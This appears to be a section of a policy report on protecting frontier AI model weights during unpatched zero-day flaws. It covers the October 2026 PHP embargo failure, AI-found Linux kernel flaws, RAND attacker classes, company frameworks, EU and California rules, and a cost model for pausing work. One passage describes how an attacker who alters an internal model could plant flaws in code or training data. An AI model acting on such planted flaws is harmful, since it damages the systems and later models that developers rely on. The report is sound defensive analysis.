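Developers often try to close the patch gap with an embargo, an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to keep it secret until everyone can update. In October 2026 an embargo failed for two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Either flaw let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

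Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* reports that the security company Calif told PHP's developers about the problem on 11 August, and that OpenAI independently traced it to the same cause. Another company, Wiz, started investigating on 19 August and reported its findings five days later. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, the developers had noticed the underlying problem in 2024 but hadn't considered it a concern.

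| Time in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official numbers spread online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces a release for 21 October, a day earlier than planned |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
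| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes corrected builds |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard for the early release because attackers could compare the corrected builds with older ones and work out the flaws. The complaint was reasonable, but the release didn't start the scanning. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* dates the first observed exploit kit to 05:11, two and a half hours before Chainguard's builds appeared. For about a third of the traffic from such tools, its senders labelled it as defensive, so scanning alone doesn't show how many attackers were at work.

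Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said his team had found the problem independently. In a statement reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, he wrote that one of the original researchers had told the company the preceding Friday that something was coming in PHP, and that an AI model given a basic prompt to look for bad PHP vulnerabilities found the same issue that night. Knowing there was something to find must have helped, much as the bounty notice helped the people who rediscovered PwnEscape. If a one-word hint is enough, an embargo protects users only until someone outside it learns which product is affected.

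When different groups keep finding the same flaw, waiting for a fix under embargo is more dangerous, but the fix is also more valuable. Calif, OpenAI, Wiz and Chainguard all found the same flaw in PHP, which suggests that PHP didn't have thousands of others that were as serious and as easy to find. Fixing it probably deprived attackers of a flaw they would otherwise have found.

### Attempts and break-ins

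Amazon recorded the attempt of 17 October on a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. It is unclear whether the early attempts would have worked on a real server, but the October attempt shows that somebody outside the group was trying to exploit the flaws before the public knew of any.

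Break-in attempts rose steeply after the fixes came out. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Yet about three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins among millions of attempts. Most involved Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet.

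Address space layout randomisation, which moves a program's code to unpredictable places in memory each time it starts, is one likely reason that most public PHP exploits didn't work reliably on real systems. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security gives this explanation in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, but he expected the exploits to improve. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* reports that the security company VulnCheck had already built an exploit that worked against several PHP versions with this sort of protection on.

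The general protection therefore seems to have worked for most servers until their owners could update, even though the secrecy failed. This is limited reassurance for an AI company, because someone who wants one developer's weights has a reason to spend weeks making an exploit work on that developer's servers, while attackers trying millions of websites can move on when it fails. The Palo Alto break-ins are also concerning because operators rely on firewalls, among other devices, to isolate a cluster.

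Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* lists temporary PHP settings that reduced the risk without removing it. It also warns operators against two operating-system memory limits because they could trigger one of the flaws. An administrator who tightened memory limits as a general precaution might therefore have increased the risk.

Turning off a feature that reports the progress of file uploads worked out better. PHP recommended this for servers that couldn't immediately update to fix one of the original flaws. On 23 October, two days after the fixes, PHP recommended the same setting for another flaw, which it didn't plan to correct until its next regular release. Operators who had left the feature off after updating didn't have to do anything new. Keeping a measure in place for a few weeks after the fix is often worthwhile if nobody misses the feature.

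### How quickly defenders can fix the flaws

Models can also write patches. OpenAI's system produced one for each of the 948 Linux flaws, and people reviewed every exploit and patch before OpenAI sent anything to the kernel's developers. The company considers automated patch generation essential "to limit the exploitation window", according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*.

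Ten days after the start, the kernel's developers had put fixes for 61 of the flaws into the main source, and fixes for another 43 were waiting to go in. A further 299 were being reported and discussed in public. If these groups don't overlap, 545 flaws, or 57%, were still at an earlier stage. The published count ends there, though OpenAI says it has sent hundreds of reports and patches and is working through the rest, starting with the most serious.

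Fixing 61 serious flaws in ten days is impressive, but at that rate fixing all 948 would take about five months, and the developers may not be able to keep up that pace. The 299 flaws under public discussion are a more immediate concern because attackers can read the discussions. They outnumbered the flaws fixed in the main source by nearly five to one, and even those fixes still had to reach operators' machines.

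TechRadar treats the 61 flaws as not entirely new, which suggests that others may have found some of them independently. If outsiders had found only half, the rediscovery rate would be about 3% in ten days, compared with RAND's 5.7% in a year. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many of its findings matched outside reports.

Writing the patch is often a small part of the work. PHP's developers took ten weeks from Calif's report to release a fix, partly because they debated how to fix the underlying problem without breaking third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Mozilla has far more staff, and over 100 people contributed code to its fixes for the 271 bugs in Firefox. AI-written patches are less useful to a small project if nobody there has time to review them.

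AI can also speed up the testing. OpenAI's *patch the planet*, which describes its programme for securing open-source software, reports that coding agents wrote the connecting code needed to compare different implementations of the same protocol. The team got results in days instead of the usual weeks or months, though experts still reviewed the candidate flaws.

Operators may gain more from AI-written fixes than the original developers do. The Internet Archive was running older versions of PHP when the language's flaws became public. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said the staff had used Claude to write fixes for those versions and local models to simulate attacks on them. The site went offline but returned within a day. An AI company could also have a model backport a kernel fix, but it would still have to test the new kernel and reboot its hosts.

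An operator needs two measurements to find out whether it installs fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws they correct. The first is the time from a correction's public appearance to its installation on the last affected host, which the operator can get from its own records. The second is the time a capable model takes to turn each new correction to the kernel, hypervisor or console into a working attack, which a security team has to measure on a test copy of the operator's systems. The team should include corrections published without a security warning, since attackers will read those too. If the attack usually comes first, the operator has to patch faster or rely on protections that work without anyone knowing about the flaw. The vCenter attackers had at least eleven weeks before a fix existed. Faster patching can't shorten that period, so the operator should also record how often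 attackers used a flaw before its correction was public.

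## Which attackers and assets temporary mitigations are too weak for

A firewall rule can stay in place until the fix arrives and still fail to protect the model if the attacker has another way in. How much that matters depends on who is attacking and whether the operator could recover what it loses.

### Where network restrictions stop being enough

RAND's 2024 study gives a fairly clear idea of the limits of temporary mitigations through its reasoning about each attacker class, though it doesn't grade the mitigations themselves. It covers 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and RAND warns that strong protection in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another.

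The middle column of the table below is an inference from RAND's reasoning. It applies to an operator who has blocked the known flaw and restricted the network. The last column gives how many independent security layers RAND recommends at the matching security level.

| Attackers | What the mitigation achieves | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs and opportunists (OC1, OC2) | Usually enough, because most will try an easier target | No number given |
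| Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Helps against outsiders who depend on the flaw, but not against insiders who already have access | 2 |
| Standard state operations (OC4) | Delays the attack at best | 4 |
| Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Very little | 8 |

Attackers with little expertise rely on ready-made toolkits that probe for known flaws. If the operator switches off the vulnerable feature, the toolkit fails and the attacker probably has nothing else to try.

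For OC3, RAND tells operators to assume that attackers have unexpected access, because they are insiders, hold zero-days or have studied the system longer than its developers. It cites the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that any code a persistent attacker can reach should count as vulnerable, even if nobody has found a bug in it yet. Temporary mitigations are still useful at this level if a second, unrelated barrier protects the weights when a mitigation fails.

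Temporary mitigations are not credible on their own against OC4 attackers. At the matching security level, RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware to enforce protections at the most critical points, and calls for specialised hardware there. Most of an operator's emergency measures, such as firewall rules, allowlists and Kubernetes policies, are software and so fall short of this requirement, though physically unplugging a cable would meet it.

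State agencies can also try repeatedly, so their chance of success over a year is higher than the single-operation chance RAND's experts estimated. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time.

RAND thought in 2024 that no operator could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against OC5 attackers. Restricting the network leaves the system connected, so it doesn't change that judgement.

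### What RAND argues and what researchers have observed

There is good evidence that states hold several zero-days at once. RAND notes that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme and a campaign against the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company, each used at least four. Armory Castle used two in its vCenter intrusion. RAND also cites a Chinese law that requires people who find flaws to tell the state before telling the product's maker. Under such a law, a state agency may be able to use a flaw before the maker has started on a fix.

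Nobody has publicly documented an attacker using dozens of zero-days against an AI developer. RAND's contrast between an attacker with two zero-days and one with fifty is an illustration, and the experts disagreed widely about how feasible it is to get access to that many. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

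RAND warns against relying only on detected attacks. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public. Their account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and the same argument could support almost any claim about secret capabilities.

The gap between criminal and state attackers may be narrowing. RAND put the market price of one zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, whereas OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,279 per exploited flaw. At that price, fifty would cost about $64,000, which a criminal group could easily afford, though it would still need a way in to use them. If state attackers are so hard to stop because of the number of zero-days they have, cheap zero-days make some criminals almost as hard to stop.

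Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers using AI to work faster and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack. In a separate year-long study, Anthropic rated 33% of attackers who used AI as medium risk or higher in the first half and 56% in the second. It could rate only attackers it had identified, so changes in detection may explain part of the rise.

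### Which losses an operator can reverse

| Asset | If an attacker steals it | If an attacker alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind a public service | Permanent loss | The operator can reload a trusted copy |
| Unreleased weights with dangerous capabilities | Permanent loss, before outsiders have prepared for the model | The operator can reload the model, but may not find everything the altered version did |
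| Training checkpoints | Permanent loss, worth most late in the run | The operator can go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work |
| Signing keys | The operator can replace the key, but can't undo what the attacker did with it | Mostly an outage |
| Research ideas | Permanent loss | Rarely a concern |

Someone who steals the weights behind a public service can do more with the model than the service's customers can, because the thief can run it without classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, Anthropic's public model Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 but more classifiers. If a developer has already published a model's weights for anyone to download, they don't need protection from theft, but users still need to know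 that their copy is genuine.

Unreleased models can be very valuable even if the developer never plans to sell them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. An attacker who altered such a model might be able to plant flaws in the company's software or in the training data for later models. Reloading the original weights would not remove those flaws.

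Axios also reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. A thief who stole a model during such a delay could attack software that defenders hadn't yet had time to secure.

Research ideas are the hardest asset to protect with network restrictions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor who stole a year's worth of ideas could match a $300 million training run for about $106 million.

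A researcher can give away an idea in a conversation or a conference talk. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought attackers of every class could exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures. The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, meaning few people know the whole of an important method. A company may reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its ideas at a lower level, but stolen weights can reveal some of the ideas behind them.

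A temporary mitigation is hardest to justify for unreleased weights that a state wants to steal, because a single theft can't be undone. The easiest cases are those where the main danger is a stolen signing key or an altered checkpoint, since the operator can repair most of the damage afterwards.

### What developers promise

Anthropic gives the most detail about which attackers it doesn't expect to stop. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It adopted these in May 2025, partly to prevent the theft of weights (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

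In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic committed to testing ASL-3 security against attackers who don't work for a state. In May 2025 the company widened its exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). The August 2026 risk report excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

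The risk report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the controls would work during a zero-day, though withholding the caveats may be sensible because they could help an attacker.

Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. But it makes this recommendation to the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone.

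Google DeepMind ties its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends security of about SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. As RAND defines it, SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates, insiders or states.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed types of control, such as access management and layered defences, but did not link them to RAND's levels or name any attackers that it excluded. It required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified suitable safeguards. That rule depended on what the model could do, not on whether the cluster holding it had an unfixed flaw.

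None of the three frameworks has a specific rule for what happens to weights during an unpatched zero-day. Anthropic's closest provision is a non-binding 2024 plan to deploy patches quickly or mitigate the risk, and to restrict devices that lack critical updates. Anthropic wrote this plan for staff devices, and they can't install an update that doesn't exist yet. Its current policy also requires it to report notable departures from its described protections, including temporary ones, but it can do so afterward.

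OpenAI's new practice of pausing work when a serious alert goes unresolved is more useful here, because staff would at least have to act within an hour. But a vendor's announcement of an unfixed flaw may not trigger an alert inside the company. A developer could easily add a rule for who decides, which copies of the weights to take offline first, and how long a mitigation may stay in place without review.

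### European and Californian requirements

Company frameworks like these became a basis for AI laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure that holds them. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

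Developers who sign the code must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others they expect. Among other measures, they must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing where feasible. Such a register might have helped OpenAI find the checkpoint it overlooked in July 2026.

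The code exempts a model from these security measures if a more capable one is already available for download. This makes sense for protecting the public, because a thief could have downloaded something better, but the developer may still lose a great deal of money if the model is stolen.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of security.

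The two systems also differ in what a developer must report after a theft. The EU code gives developers five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach, including stolen weights. Under SB 53, stolen or altered weights count as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results. A developer could therefore discover a theft that has physically hurt nobody and have no duty to report it to California under that provision.

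Neither the code nor SB 53 specifies when developers should stop work because of an unpatched flaw. But if a developer voluntarily includes such a rule in its published framework, SB 53 requires the developer to follow it.

### When stopping costs less than the risk

An operator can compare the daily cost of stopping with the expected loss from theft that stopping prevents. Stopping is worthwhile if

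(p − s) × L > C

where p is the daily probability of theft with the mitigation in place, s is the probability while the work is stopped, L is the loss from a theft and C is the daily cost of stopping.

The numbers here are illustrative. Idling 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day. If a theft would cost $10 billion and stopping would reduce the probability of theft to zero, the operator should stop once the daily probability of theft exceeds 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100. At $3 an hour, the threshold rises to 0.072%.

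The answer changes a lot if the operator counts harm to other people. A stolen model might help someone attack hospitals or develop a weapon, and the developer would pay for little of that. But delay can also harm outsiders, so the last column of the table adds $20 million a day for harm to customers and defenders who must wait for a better model.

| Total loss from a theft | Break-even probability, counting idle accelerators | Break-even probability, also counting outsiders' cost of delay |
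|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, all borne by the company | 0.048% | 0.25% |
| $100 billion, including harm to outsiders | 0.0048% | 0.025% |
| $1 trillion, including harm to outsiders | 0.00048% | 0.0025% |

Suppose the true probability is 0.02% a day and the total harm would be $100 billion. If the company counted only its own $10 billion loss, it would keep running, because its expected loss is $2 million a day and stopping costs $4.8 million. Society's expected loss is $20 million a day, so stopping is worthwhile unless the delay is very costly to others. This is a good reason not to base the decision entirely on the company's own costs.

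Stopping often does not reduce the risk to zero. If the operator idles the accelerators but leaves the checkpoints online, p and s could be almost the same, and the operator would spend $4.8 million a day for very little protection.

The strongest attackers make it harder to decide whether to stop until a fix arrives. Suppose a state already has a 0.10% daily chance of stealing the weights, and a new flaw raises it to 0.11%. Stopping removes the full 0.11% for those days, but most of that risk existed before the flaw and will return afterwards. If it justifies stopping now, it would justify stopping at any other time too. The flaw itself adds only 0.01 percentage points, which is an expected loss of $1 million a day if a theft costs $10 billion.

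If a criminal group depends on the flaw, and the flaw raises its daily chance of success from 0.001% to 0.2%, a mitigation that doesn't work leaves an added expected loss of about $20 million a day. Stopping until the fix arrives is then clearly worthwhile. An operator mainly worried about a state with many zero-days gains less from waiting for one fix. It should keep the weights offline until it has a design that can withstand a single exploit, or accept a large risk every day.

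### Why the probability is hard to estimate

A record without thefts is less reassuring than it seems. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 3/n. If five developers had each gone three years without a theft, those 5,475 company-days would give an upper limit of 0.055% a day, slightly above the 0.048% at which stopping becomes worthwhile. To show that the risk is below the 0.0048% threshold for a $100 billion loss, the five companies would each need about 34 years without a theft.

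This calculation also assumes that the developers would have noticed every theft, and that a day with an unfixed flaw is no more dangerous than any other day. The second assumption is clearly wrong. A better estimate would start with how many people can reach the flaw, whether a working exploit exists, and whether anyone has already tried to use it against the operator. Even then, estimates from two competent security teams could easily differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the decision.

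The risk of weight theft may also be rising. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as the company adds computing from providers whose security varies. It also expects thieves to want the weights more as it makes its models harder to copy or misuse in other ways.

### The case for continuing

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights, and the large break-ins of 2026 don't seem to have changed that. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models involved files the companies had already shared. Some attackers may not need the weights. In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key that gave them about two weeks of access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic says they never reached the weights.

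This record is evidence against the most alarming estimates. If criminals could steal weights easily, at least one group would probably have tried to sell a closed model or demanded a ransom for it. The record is much weaker evidence about states, which would have good reasons to keep a theft secret and use the model themselves.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. An operator facing a zero-day has a similar problem, but it can reverse a halt in operations within days, so acting early is a smaller commitment than passing a law.

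Stopping also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against a long pause in development by one company, but a much weaker one against a stop of a week or two. A careless competitor would also gain more from obtaining the stolen weights than from having two extra weeks.

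Shutting systems down may hurt defenders more than it helps competitors. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software, and OpenAI's model wrote patches for 948 Linux flaws. Taking such models offline could leave some flaws unfixed for longer, including flaws in the software that protects the weights. But stopping a training run only delays the next model, and defenders can keep using the current one. If the flaw affects both the training and serving systems, the operator can stop training first and move a small service for defenders to hosts that don't have the flaw.
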